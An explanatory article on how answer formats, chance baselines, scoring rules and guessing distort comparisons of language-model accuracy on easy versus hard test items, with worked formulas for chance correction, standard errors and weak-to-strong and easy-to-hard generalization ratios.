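# Answer format, chance baselines and scoring rules as confounds when easy and hard test items are compared

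## What is being compared when a model is tested on easy and hard items?

Easy-to-hard generalization is the ability of a machine-learning model to solve hard problems after training only on easy ones. To measure it, researchers divide a set of questions into an easy and a hard group, train a language model on easy questions with their correct answers, and count how many hard questions it then gets right. In a related design, weak-to-strong supervision, a small model labels the training questions, and a larger model learns from those labels, including the mistakes. Both designs compare test scores, which depend on the model's ability and the difficulty of the questions, but also on whether the model picks its answer from a list or writes it out, how long the list is, and what the grader accepts as correct. If the answer format or grading differs between the easy and the hard questions, part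 of a measured difference in scores comes from that rather than from ability or difficulty.

### Why researchers train on easy items

Correct labels for hard problems are scarce and expensive. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, point to specialised physics questions on which PhD holders and PhD students can err as much as 40% of the time. Audits of benchmarks (standard test sets) have since found similar problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, another collection of very hard expert-written questions, found 16 reference answers unphysical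 or incorrect. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics*, excluded 86 of 202 physics questions as defective, although their auditors looked only at questions that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt.

A developer who wants thousands of training questions at this level has to accept noisy labels or pay a lot for clean ones. Training on easier questions with reliable answers avoids this problem, provided that what the model learns transfers to harder questions.

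The weak-to-strong design addresses a more distant worry. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, expect that humans will one day have to supervise models much more capable than themselves and will be able to do so only weakly. They replace the human with a small model and test how much a large model can learn from its flawed labels. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, explain that weak-to-strong supervision covers the hard tasks but is unreliable, while easy-to-hard supervision is reliable but covers only the easy tasks. In both designs the experimenters still need correct answers to the test questions, so they use problems that are hard for somebody but already solved by somebody else.

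An easy/hard split divides test or training items into an easy and a hard group by some measure of difficulty. Sun and colleagues use the five levels that come with MATH, a set of competition problems, and treat levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. Hase and colleagues try seven measures, among them school grade, expert rating, the number of reasoning steps, and the length of the question or answer. They find only low correlations between these measures, so an item that is hard by one is often not especially hard by another. In some of their experiments, Burns and colleagues instead measure an item's difficulty by the smallest model that consistently gets it right.

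### Answer formats and scoring rules

The answer format is the form a response must take. The table gives an invented item for each main format, along with its chance baseline *c*, which is the expected score of a responder who knows nothing and guesses uniformly. With *m* options and one correct answer, *c* is 1/*m*.

| Answer format | Example item | Chance baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Is 91 a prime number? (No) | 50% |
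| Choice between two answers | Which is larger, 2¹⁰ or 10³? (2¹⁰) | 50% |
| Choice among *m* options, here four | Which planet has the shortest year: Mars, Venus, Mercury or Earth? (Mercury) | 25% |
| Free response | What is 17 × 23? (391) | close to 0% |

Chance baselines assume uniform guessing by convention, but a responder can sometimes beat them without knowing anything about the subject. If 54% of the answers in a yes/no test are "no", a model that always answers "no" scores 54%, which is called the majority-class baseline. Burns and colleagues remove this advantage by balancing the two classes in their language tasks, so that a model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on each task.

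The same study shows that the format is the experimenter's choice, not a fixed property of the problem. Most readers would think of a science question with four candidate answers as one multiple-choice item. Burns and colleagues split it into separate items, each pairing the question with one candidate, and the model judges whether that candidate is correct. They keep equal numbers of right and wrong candidates, so the baseline moves from 25% to 50% even though the subject matter is unchanged.

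A scoring rule then turns the response into marks. Exact match gives full credit only if the whole answer agrees with the reference, and partial credit gives a fraction of the marks for a partly correct answer. For example, the answer to the item "List the prime numbers between 10 and 20" is 11, 13, 17 and 19. A model that lists 11, 13 and 17 scores 0 under exact match and 0.75 under a partial-credit rule that gives a quarter of a mark for each correct number. The two rules usually give the same score on a multiple-choice item with one correct letter, which is one reason people seldom notice the scoring rule until they move to free response.

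What counts as "exact" also varies. Sun and colleagues normalize final answers before comparing them, rewriting them in a standard form so that harmless differences in notation do not count as errors. FrontierMath requires the model to submit a short program that returns the answer, and awards one point or none.

### The accuracy gap and the two ratios

The simplest comparison is the accuracy gap, which is accuracy on easy items minus accuracy on hard items. If a model gets 80% of the easy items and 55% of the hard ones right (invented numbers), the gap is 25 points. The model stays the same while the items change, so the gap reflects any other differences between the two groups of items as well as difficulty.

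Studies of training usually do the reverse. They hold the test fixed and change the supervision. Burns and colleagues summarise three scores on one test in a ratio, performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

The student is the strong model after training on the weak model's labels. The strong ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than the weak model, and a PGR of 1 means that it reaches the strong ceiling.

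One of their experiments, on images, has a supervisor called AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. It labels pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection for image recognition, and is right on 56.6% of the test pictures. The strong model is a DINO ResNet-50, a network that learned its representation of images without any labels. With a simple classifier trained on AlexNet's labels it reaches 60.7%, and with correct labels it reaches 63.7%. So the student gained 4.1 points out of a possible 7.1:

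PGR = (60.7 − 56.6) / (63.7 − 56.6) = 4.1 / 7.1 ≈ 58%

The same experiment with a larger DINO model shows that a more accurate student can have a lower PGR. The larger model scores 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%. It gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of about 42%. This is lower than the smaller model's PGR because the larger model had a larger gap to close.

Hase and colleagues use a similar ratio for easy-to-hard work, supervision gap recovered (SGR):

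SGR = (easy-trained − unsupervised) / (hard-trained − unsupervised)

All three scores come from hard test items. "Unsupervised" is the same model answering without any training examples. In an invented example, a model scores 40% on the hard items without training, 54% after training on easy items and 56% after training on hard ones. Training on easy items then recovers 14 of the 16 points gained by training on hard ones, an SGR of 87.5%. Hase and colleagues measure from the untrained strong model because, in their experiments, it far outperforms a weaker model that has had supervision. Measuring from the weaker model would count ability the strong model already had as a gain from training.

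Either ratio can fall outside the range 0 to 1. Sun and colleagues report neither, explaining that their models trained on easy problems sometimes beat models trained on the whole range, so "recovered" doesn't describe the result well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, use a measure that needs no trained ceiling. They call it headroom closed, and it is the gain in score divided by the distance from the starting score to a perfect score. PGR is still used in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, where Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of AI agents the task of raising it.

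Because PGR and SGR each use scores from a single test, a difference in format between easy and hard items does not affect them in the way it affects an accuracy gap. Format matters again when ratios from different tests are compared. Burns and colleagues, for example, report PGR for three kinds of task that differ in format as well as subject: yes/no language tasks, chess puzzles in which the model writes out a move, and a preference task in which it compares two responses.

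### How format gets mixed up with difficulty

Suppose the easy items in a test are mostly multiple choice and the hard items mostly free response. The model's score will probably fall from easy to hard, partly because the problems are harder and partly because free response is a harder format. The two scores alone are not enough to work out how much of the fall is due to each cause. Format is therefore a confound, which is a second cause that varies with the one under study.

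*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how language models reason about statistics, uses four exams with different mixes of question formats. Multiple-choice questions make up 25 of the 28 in the high-school exam and 8 of the 16 in the doctoral exam, so a fall in raw score between those two levels would partly reflect the change in format. Format is only loosely linked to level, though, since one of the two introductory college exams is entirely multiple choice and the other is entirely short answer. The samples are also small.

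Format can enter a comparison by three routes: the guessing floor, the scoring rule and the difficulty label.

The guessing floor is the score expected from guessing alone. If the easy items on a test are yes/no and the hard items are free-response, guessing alone scores about 50% on the easy items and about 0% on the hard ones. This 50-point accuracy gap comes entirely from the answer format. The effect is smaller for real models because they can answer some items without guessing. Researchers can correct scores for chance, which requires some assumptions, or remove the items that are easy to guess. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* does the latter, keeping only the 144 exact-match questions among 178 text-only physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

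The score a model can get by guessing can also change with difficulty, even when the format is constant. Wen and colleagues built a set of coding items in which the model judges whether a program is correct. If the hard problems had come with more incorrect programs than the easy ones, a model could have beaten 50% by recognising a hard problem and answering "false". They therefore balanced true and false labels at every difficulty level, not just across the whole set.

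A scoring rule can give a correct answer too few marks. PHYBench, a physics benchmark, grades formulas by how far the written expression is from the reference. In one case that Ansari and colleagues reproduce, GPT-5.6-Sol gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and scored zero because the reference was written as √6P/18, which is equal. GPT-5.6-Sol's average score on the benchmark was 26.5% under the original grading. It was 90.2% after the auditors dropped 13 flawed questions out of 100, switched to a language model as judge and changed the prompt used to elicit answers. Dropping the questions alone could have raised the score to about 30% at most, so most of the rise came from the changes in grading and prompting. This kind of mistake is unlikely in multiple-choice grading, which only requires reading a letter. If the hard items in a test are the ones with long formulas, marks lost to the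 scoring rule will be mistaken for an effect of difficulty.

The difficulty label is the least obvious route, because here format acts before anyone computes a score, by influencing which items end up in the hard group. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimate difficulty from the right and wrong answers of thousands of language models. They use item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers jointly. In their version, the probability that a model of ability θ answers an item of difficulty β correctly is

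P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

This probability approaches 0 for a model whose ability is far below the item's difficulty. But such a model still answers a four-option item correctly about a quarter of the time if it guesses uniformly. The formula has no term for guessing, so correct guesses lower the estimate of β, and in a pool of mixed formats, items with few options can look easier than they are. Kordi and colleagues fit each of their six datasets separately, so any such effect can arise only from format differences within a dataset.

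Baseline scores can differ widely between datasets even within a single, careful study, as they do across the four datasets in Hase and colleagues. ARC contains school science questions, MMLU-STEM-5 contains questions in science, mathematics and computing, StrategyQA contains general-knowledge trivia, and GSM8K contains mathematical word problems. The table gives one easy/hard split for each dataset and the baseline score listed in the study.

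| Dataset | Answer format | Easy items | Hard items | Score without knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Multiple choice | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 25% |
| MMLU-STEM-5 | Multiple choice | High school | College | 25% |
| StrategyQA | Yes/no | 1–2 reasoning steps | 4–5 reasoning steps | 53.9% (majority class) |
| GSM8K | Free response | 2–3 reasoning steps | 6–11 reasoning steps | 0% |

A score of 50% is respectable on GSM8K, but on StrategyQA it is worse than giving the same answer to every question. Chance baselines differ between datasets, but the easy and hard items within each dataset share a format. Even the study's widest difficulty gap, between third-grade ARC questions in training and college-level MMLU questions in the test, is between datasets with the same 25% chance baseline. An accuracy gap between easy StrategyQA items and hard GSM8K items could partly reflect their different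 baselines.

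## How much of an accuracy gap can guessing create or hide?

Guessing can make the accuracy gap between easy and hard items larger or smaller than the gap in what a language model knows, and it can reverse the order of the two groups. The size of the effect depends on how many options the items have and how many answers the language model doesn't know. A simple account of test-taking, the know-or-guess model, is enough to calculate it.

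### The know-or-guess model

The know-or-guess model assumes that on each item a test-taker either knows the answer and gets it right, or knows nothing and picks one of the options at random. The knowledge rate, *k*, is the share of items that the test-taker answers from knowledge. Suppose a language model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option items (invented numbers, like all those in this section that come without a source). It guesses on the other 40 and gets about 10 of them right, so it scores about 70%. In general,

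accuracy = k + (1 − k)c

where *c* is the chance baseline. The first term is what the test-taker knows and the second is its lucky guesses. In free response *c* is close to 0, so accuracy is close to *k*.

Examiners also assumed uniform guessing when they began to adjust human students' scores for guessing. Frary (1988), in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, calls this assumption simplistic because a student who can rule out one wrong option beats chance by guessing among the rest. Language models can also gain more from the options than uniform guessing would give them, and *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) proposes a way to measure the difference. The figures below therefore show only the effect of uniform guessing.

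To get the accuracy gap, write the equation once for the easy items (subscript 1) and once for the hard items (subscript 2), and subtract:

accuracy gap = (k₁ − k₂) + (1 − k₁)c₁ − (1 − k₂)c₂

So the measured gap is the gap in knowledge, plus the lucky guesses on easy items, minus the lucky guesses on hard items. If both groups have the same chance baseline, this simplifies to

accuracy gap = (1 − c)(k₁ − k₂)

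When easy and hard items share an answer format, guessing shrinks the accuracy gap between them. The language model lacks the answer to more of the hard items, so it guesses more often on them and gains more from guessing. With four options the measured gap is three quarters of the gap in knowledge, and with two options it is half.

### One gap in knowledge, nine measured gaps

Suppose a language model can answer 80% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones without guessing, a 30-point gap. The table gives the accuracy gap for each combination of three formats, with each group's score in brackets.

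| | Hard: free response (50%) | Hard: four options (62.5%) | Hard: two options (75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: free response (80%) | 30 points | 17.5 points | 5 points |
| Easy: four options (85%) | 35 points | 22.5 points | 10 points |
| Easy: two options (90%) | 40 points | 27.5 points | 15 points |

The same knowledge produces accuracy gaps of 5 to 40 points, depending on the answer formats. Guessing adds 10 points to the gap if the easy items have two options and the hard ones are free response, but removes 12.5 points if the easy items are free response and the hard ones have four options.

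Guessing can shrink this gap more than it can widen it, because the language model guesses on half of the hard items but only a fifth of the easy ones. Switching from free response to two options raises the score on the hard items by 25 points and the score on the easy items by 10. This imbalance grows as language models improve on the easy items. One that knows 95% of them gains only 2.5 points from a two-option format, so the format of the hard items matters much more than that of the easy ones.

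The effects of guessing can also cancel out when the formats differ. If the easy items have two options and the hard ones have five, the scores are 90% and 60%, and the 30-point accuracy gap equals the gap in knowledge. This is a coincidence of the numbers chosen, and a language model with other knowledge rates would show some distortion on the same test.

The diagonal of the table applies to studies that keep the format constant within each dataset, as Hase and colleagues do. Under the know-or-guess model, the same 30-point gap in knowledge would appear as 22.5 points on their four-option science questions, 15 points on their yes/no trivia questions and 30 points on their free-response mathematics problems. A reader comparing the raw gaps could wrongly conclude that difficulty matters twice as much in mathematics as in trivia.

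Adding options reduces the shrinkage. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes doing this without writing new wrong answers, by presenting several questions together and pooling their options in one list. Five questions with four options each share a list of 20, so the chance of guessing any one answer falls from 25% to 5%. If both groups of items used this format, the 30-point gap in knowledge would appear as 28.5 points. But pooling can also lower a language model's score beyond the effect of the lower guessing baseline, because a model that picked the right answer only as the least implausible of four may now choose an option from another question.

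When the two groups have different formats, guessing can also reverse their order of accuracy. Suppose a language model can answer 50% of the easy, free-response items and 40% of the hard, four-option items without guessing. It scores 50% on the easy items and 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 55% on the hard ones, so the hard items look easier. If the hard items had six options, both groups would score 50%, and with seven or more the easy items would score higher. Under the know-or-guess model, a shared baseline can never cause a reversal, because it multiplies the gap by a positive number.

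### Correcting for chance

Solving the know-or-guess equation for *k* gives chance-corrected accuracy:

k = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c)

This sets the score expected from guessing to 0 and a perfect score to 1. In the reversal example, the 55% score on the hard items becomes (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 40%, and the easy items are again 10 points ahead.

Examiners have long used an equivalent formula. They count the right answers, *R*, and subtract the wrong answers, *W*, divided by the number of options minus one:

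corrected marks = R − W / (m − 1)

A student who guesses on four-option items gets about three wrong for every one right, so three wrong answers suggest one lucky guess. Frary gives the example of a student who knows none of the answers and guesses on 40 such items. The expected result is 10 right and 30 wrong, and subtracting a third of the wrong answers gives a corrected score of 10 − 30/3 = 0.

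To see that this is the same correction, divide by the number of items, *N*. If the student answers everything, *R*/*N* is the accuracy, *a*, and *W*/*N* is 1 − *a*, so

a − (1 − a) / (m − 1) = (ma − 1) / (m − 1) = (a − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

Since *c* is 1/*m*, the last expression is chance-corrected accuracy.

The two formulas give different results when a student leaves items blank. In another of Frary's examples, a student gets 25 of 50 five-option items right and 12 wrong, and leaves 13 blank. The examiner's formula gives 25 − 12/4 = 22 marks, or 44%. Chance-corrected accuracy computed from the raw score of 50% is 37.5%, because it counts the 13 blanks as wrong guesses.

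Language models also leave blanks, for example when they refuse to answer or produce something other than an option letter. If the grader marks these responses wrong, the correction subtracts for guesses the model never made. Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025) warn in *STEER-ME*, a benchmark of microeconomics questions, that such responses can make a model appear worse than random guessing. Where they have access to a model's output probabilities, they compare only the probabilities of the valid option letters, so the model always gives an answer.

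If every item on a test has the same number of options and is answered, the correction for guessing multiplies every score by one positive constant and adds another. It therefore changes neither the ranking of language models on that test nor PGR. The correction matters when comparing scores across answer formats.

*Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) trains language models to recognise the effects of quantization in generated text. Quantization stores a model's numerical weights with fewer bits to save memory. In one format, the model picks which of two texts was generated at a given precision, so *c* is 1/2. In another, it picks from three texts, so *c* is 1/3. After training, accuracy is nearly equal in the two formats, at about 61% with two texts and about 60% with three. Applying the correction to these rounded figures gives 22% with two texts and 40% with three.

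The three-text figure is probably too generous. The trained models usually recognise text from the most heavily compressed version but confuse the other two. When the target is one of those two, they can rule out the third option and guess between the remaining two. Even so, the raw scores are a poor guide to which task the models do better.

### When the number of options varies within a test

When a test mixes items with different numbers of options, one simple way to correct for guessing is to average the chance baselines and correct the overall score once. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) reports such an average, 25.04%, as the score that guessing would give on its test. The average is the right measure of that score. It is also safe to use for the correction if the number of options barely varies, as a figure so close to 25% suggests, or if the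 language model knows the same share of items whatever the number of options.

Comparisons of easy and hard items often break the second condition. The language model in the earlier example knows 80% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones. The two groups are the same size, so if the easy items have four options and the hard ones eight, the average chance baseline is 18.75%.

| | Easy items | Hard items | Gap |
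|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 85% | 56.3% | 28.8 points |
| Corrected with the average baseline | 81.5% | 46.2% | 35.4 points |
| Corrected with each item's own baseline | 80% | 50% | 30 points |

The average baseline subtracts too little from the easy items and too much from the hard ones. Here, that makes the measured gap less accurate than it would be with no correction.

Two recent benchmarks avoid this by correcting each item separately. Fan, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *MuseBench*, test whether language models that can process video understand the intentions behind films, games and other works of art. Their single-answer questions have between four and eight options. For question *i* with *Kᵢ* options, they define chance-adjusted accuracy as

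CAAᵢ = (aᵢ − 1/Kᵢ) / (1 − 1/Kᵢ)

where *aᵢ* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer always scores 1. A wrong answer scores −1/(Kᵢ − 1), which is −1/3 with four options and −1/7 with eight. The penalty is smaller with eight options because a guesser gets about seven wrong for every one right, so each wrong answer stands for fewer lucky guesses. Averaged over all the single-answer questions, a random guesser has an expected score of 0, and the random baseline in the study scored 0.02%. Fan and colleagues do not apply this correction to the benchmark's overall accuracy, which also includes questions with several correct answers, so the overall figure still depends on the mix of formats.

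Raman and colleagues score each question the same way as MuseBench, but present the rule as an examiner's penalty for wrong answers. Their normalized accuracy gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts 1/(options − 1) for a wrong one. Their benchmark covers many skills, which they call elements, and the number of options can differ between elements. They write the formula as a sum over questions, and a language model's score on an element is the average over that element's questions.

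Correction by item can also separate two language models with the same raw score. Imagine a test with 50 four-option items and 50 eight-option items. Model A gets 40 of the four-option items and 20 of the eight-option items right, and model B gets 20 and 40. Both score 60%, but after correction by item, A scores 52.4% and B scores 48.6%. B scores lower, even though it did better on the items that are harder to guess, because it knew few of the four-option answers and guesses succeed more often on those items. Under the know-or-guess model, about 11 of B's right answers were lucky guesses, compared with about 8 of A's.

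Izawa and colleagues correct each format separately and then average the results, so each format has equal weight however many items it contains. The equivalent for an easy/hard comparison is to correct each format separately within each group before combining the results. If one group has more yes/no items than the other, the format weights should also be the same in both groups. Otherwise, the difference in the mix of formats can still affect the averages.

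### Sampling noise near the floor

Correcting for guessing removes its average effect, but luck can still affect scores on a particular test. Frary points out that a student who guesses unusually well keeps that advantage under the correction formula.

The usual measure of this luck is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the score that an unlimited supply of similar items would give. For raw accuracy *a* on *N* items, the standard error is √(a(1 − a)/N). The correction divides by 1 − *c*, so it multiplies the standard error by 1/(1 − *c*), which is 1.33 for four options and 2 for two.

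The medical test has 3,842 questions, and *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* gives a 95% margin of about ±1.6 points for a single run. Correcting for guessing widens this to about ±2.1 points. The study's untrained baseline, which compares numerical representations of the question and the options, scores 33.97%. That is 8.9 points above chance in raw accuracy and 11.9 points above zero after correction. Correction increases both the distance from chance and the margin of error by a third, so the evidence that the baseline beats chance is as strong as before.

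The real loss shows up in a comparison with free response. Substituting the know-or-guess equation into the standard error gives

standard error of corrected accuracy = √((1 − k)(k + 1/(m − 1)) / N)

The term 1/(m − 1) disappears in free response, where guessing almost never works. The table shows the standard errors for a group of 400 items.

| Knowledge rate | Free response | Four options | Two options |
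|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 points | 3.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 50% | 2.5 points | 3.2 points | 4.3 points |
| 80% | 2.0 points | 2.4 points | 3.0 points |

Answer format affects a test's precision much more when the language model knows few of the answers than when it knows most of them. If the model knows 10% of the answers, a four-option test needs 4.3 times as many items as a free-response test to reach the same precision, and a two-option test needs 11 times as many. If it knows 80%, the multiples are 1.4 and 2.25. This is a problem for studies of difficulty, because language models know few of the answers to hard items.

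*Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* describes guessing on human exams as random error that makes scores less reliable. *Efficient Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* reports that counting right answers estimates ability with about as much error as also subtracting for wrong ones, although its human test-takers can leave items blank. Raman and colleagues cite *To Guess or Not to Guess* for their correction, but in that paper Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993) prefer simply counting right answers in human exams, partly because this discourages students from leaving blanks. Their argument is about how students respond to a scoring rule, so it has little bearing on a correction that researchers apply after a language model has answered every item.

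When scores are near chance, correcting for guessing can also turn a small raw difference into a large relative one. On questions about maximising a firm's profit, Raman and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 33.2% when it could see the options while reasoning, and 27.1% when it saw them only afterwards. The raw score fell by less than a fifth. Assuming four options, as in the sample question they print, the corrected score fell from 10.9% to 2.8%, a loss of about three quarters. The corrected scores better reflect the change in the model's performance above chance, but they are imprecise. With 500 questions, the standard error of the lower corrected score would be about 2.7 points, nearly as large as the score itself.

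Noise can push corrected scores below zero, even though a knowledge rate cannot be negative. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) ask language models to produce an answer or example and then judge their own work. They apply the same correction to the rate of agreement. GPT-5 scored −0.05 on one of their tests, with a standard error of 0.16, which is compatible with chance. Mistral Large scored −0.44 on another, with a standard error of 0.18. Uniform guessing would rarely produce a score that low, so something else probably caused it.

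Replacing negative scores with zero introduces a bias. A language model that guesses on every item will score above zero on some tests and below zero on others, so setting only the negative scores to zero leaves a positive average. With 400 two-option items, that average would be about 2 points. The model would then seem to do slightly better than guessing on very hard items, and the gap between easy and hard items would look smaller than it is.

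## When does correcting for chance give the wrong answer?

The correction for chance gives the wrong answer when a language model's guesses succeed more or less often than 1/*m*. Partial knowledge, clues in the options and uneven answer keys can raise the success rate, while refusals and false beliefs can lower it. For the same error in the assumed success rate, the corrected score is further off on hard items, because the model guesses on more of them.

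### The dispute over partial knowledge

Exam researchers have criticised the know-or-guess assumption for more than seventy years. *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions* (Freeman, 1952) lists several things that weaken it, including partial knowledge, the ability to eliminate options and habits of choosing answers in certain positions. *Some Notes on Corrections for Guessing and Related Problems* (Lindquist and Hoover, 2015) reprints a 1950s paper in which Lindquist proposed replacing the formulas with a more realistic approach based on data.

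Part of the dispute is about whether students should answer when unsure. Under the examiner's formula, a blind guess and a blank have the same expected mark. *To Guess or Not to Guess* shows that answering therefore never lowers a student's expected mark. Answering with partial knowledge generally raises it, so corrected scores include a reward for doing so.

The rest of the dispute is about what a corrected score means, and this applies to language models too. Frary describes a student who knows none of the answers to 15 four-option items but can rule out one wrong option on each. Guessing among the other three gives about 5 right and 10 wrong, and a corrected score of 5 − 10/3 = 1⅔ marks, although the student knows no answers. In general, a test-taker who can rule out *e* of the *m* options on every item, and guesses among the rest, has an expected corrected score of

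e / ((m − 1)(m − e))

A language model that can rule out two of four options on every item scores 50% without knowing any of the answers. Correcting for chance lowers this to 33%, but the model might score 0 on a free-response version of the test.

The 33% correctly measures performance above chance, since the model knows something about each item, but it is 33 points too high as an estimate of the share of answers the model could produce unaided. Frary warns against using corrected scores to estimate fill-in-the-blank scores, yet comparing easy multiple-choice items with hard free-response items depends on that estimate. People also recognise answers they could not have produced, and Frary says only experiments can show how much this adds.

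### What a wrong guessing rate does to the accuracy gap

The effective guessing rate, *g*, is the rate at which a particular model is right on items it does not know. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)g. Applying the usual correction, which assumes that *g* equals *c*, gives

corrected accuracy = k + (1 − k)(g − c) / (1 − c)

The second term is the error. It is zero when *g* equals *c* and otherwise grows with the share of items the model cannot answer without guessing.

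The table again uses the hypothetical language model that knows 80% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones. All items have four options, so the correction assumes a guessing rate of 25%. The true gap in knowledge is always 30 points.

| Effective guessing rate (easy, hard) | Raw scores (easy, hard) | Corrected scores (easy, hard) | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25% | 85%, 62.5% | 80%, 50% | 30 points |
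| 50%, 50% | 90%, 75% | 86.7%, 66.7% | 20 points |
| 50%, 25% | 90%, 62.5% | 86.7%, 50% | 36.7 points |
| 25%, 50% | 85%, 75% | 80%, 66.7% | 13.3 points |
| 15%, 15% | 83%, 57.5% | 77.3%, 43.3% | 34 points |

If the model can eliminate options on both easy and hard items, the corrected gap is still too small. If it can eliminate them only on easy items, the corrected gap of 36.7 points is further from the truth than the raw gap of 27.5. The correction cannot distinguish these cases because it multiplies any gap between two groups of four-option items by 4/3, whatever produced the gap.

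### Choosing an answer without seeing the question

Researchers can look for clues in the options by deleting the question and asking a language model to choose anyway. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, did this with 12 models, using 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a collection of graduate-level questions. All the models scored well above chance. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives figures for SuperGPQA, HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and MMMU-Pro, which asks about images. The last column of the table shows the score that the correction would give a model that had never seen the question.

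| Benchmark | Chance baseline | Best or reported score from options alone | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 70% | 60% |
| ARC | about 25% | 55.7% (GPT-5) | 41% |
| MMMU-Pro (image also removed) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |

Adding options lowers the chance baseline, but it may not lower the score achievable from clues. SuperGPQA's 34% is above the 25% that uniform guessing would give with only four options.

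Some of these clues have nothing to do with the subject. One ARC question asks which object best demonstrates an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only one that didn't belong in a kitchen. When Balepur, Desai and Rudinger replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle as the odd one out.

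Other successes involve real knowledge. The same study classified the written reasoning behind 180 answers to ARC items. The models sometimes used superficial clues, but more often they recalled facts about the options, discarded false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When they tried to work out the question, their guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time if they chose the right answer and 9% of the time if they chose a wrong one. A model that reconstructs a question and then answers it shows some of the knowledge the item was meant to test.

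For this reason, a score from options alone should not simply replace *c* in the correction. That score also averages over all the items, including those the model would answer without guessing if given the question. The effective guessing rate covers only the items on which the model would have to guess, and its accuracy from the options may be lower on those. On the other hand, the question can help the model eliminate options that seem plausible in isolation. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* adds that a model may not use the clues in the options at all when it has the question.

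Poor distractors (wrong options) are one source of clues to the answer on a multiple-choice item. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to look for flaws in such items. It counts an item as having a shortcut only if models can answer it from the options alone without correctly inferring the question. The best automatic judge, GPT-5, agreed with human annotators on 82% of a validation sample, compared with 64% for a rule that never reports a shortcut.

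The study also examined MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per item. Its designers had used a language model to write extra distractors, which lowered scores as intended, but some of the new distractors were implausible and others were correct answers. Implausible distractors raise scores. If six of ten options are implausible, a model that can rule them out but knows nothing else guesses among four and is right 25% of the time, not 10%. Extra correct answers lower scores, because if two options are correct and the key accepts only one, even a model that knows the subject can be marked wrong.

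### Preferences for certain positions

Language models can also favour an option because of its position or letter. *SCOPE* (2025) found that on four-option items, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the ChatGPT and Llama models it tested chose the first option most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro markedly favoured the third. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved each correct answer through all four positions and found that some models avoided D. *GYROval* (2026) summarises this literature and describes the size of the effect as well established but its direction as disputed.

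A position preference changes the guessing rate only if the correct answers are unevenly distributed. If a model guesses position *j* with probability *qⱼ*, and a share *pⱼ* of the correct answers are in that position, its expected guessing rate is

g = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₘqₘ

When every *pⱼ* is 1/*m*, this equals 1/*m* however often the model picks each position. In the study of pedagogical knowledge, the correct answers were spread roughly evenly across the four positions, and the ordinary score was very close to the average over those positions.

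Correct answers can be spread evenly across the letters in a whole test but unevenly within the easy and hard groups. In an invented example, a model guessing on four-option items picks A 60% of the time and divides its other guesses equally. If A is correct on 40% of the easy items and 10% of the hard ones, and the other letters are correct equally often within each group, the model's guesses are right on 32% of easy items and 18% of hard ones. Balancing the correct letters at each level of difficulty, as Wen and colleagues did, removes this difference.

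*Scoring and keying multiple choice tests* (2005) criticises key balancing in human exams and argues that there are better solutions. With a language model, researchers can go further and ask the same item repeatedly with the correct answer in each position, as *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) does. This removes any advantage from a key that happens to match the model's preferred positions, but the preference can still lower the average score if it makes the model miss items it would otherwise answer correctly.

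### Are the effects stronger on easy or hard items?

Nobody appears to have measured the effective guessing rate separately for the easy and hard items of one benchmark. The closest evidence compares whole benchmarks. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger found that removing the question greatly reduced the models' accuracy on ARC and MMLU. On the harder SuperGPQA, three of the models, answering without reasoning first, scored about the same whether or not they saw the question. Clues in the options may therefore account for a larger share of success on hard items, at least for weaker models. Seeing the question made a noticeably larger difference when these three models were allowed to reason first.

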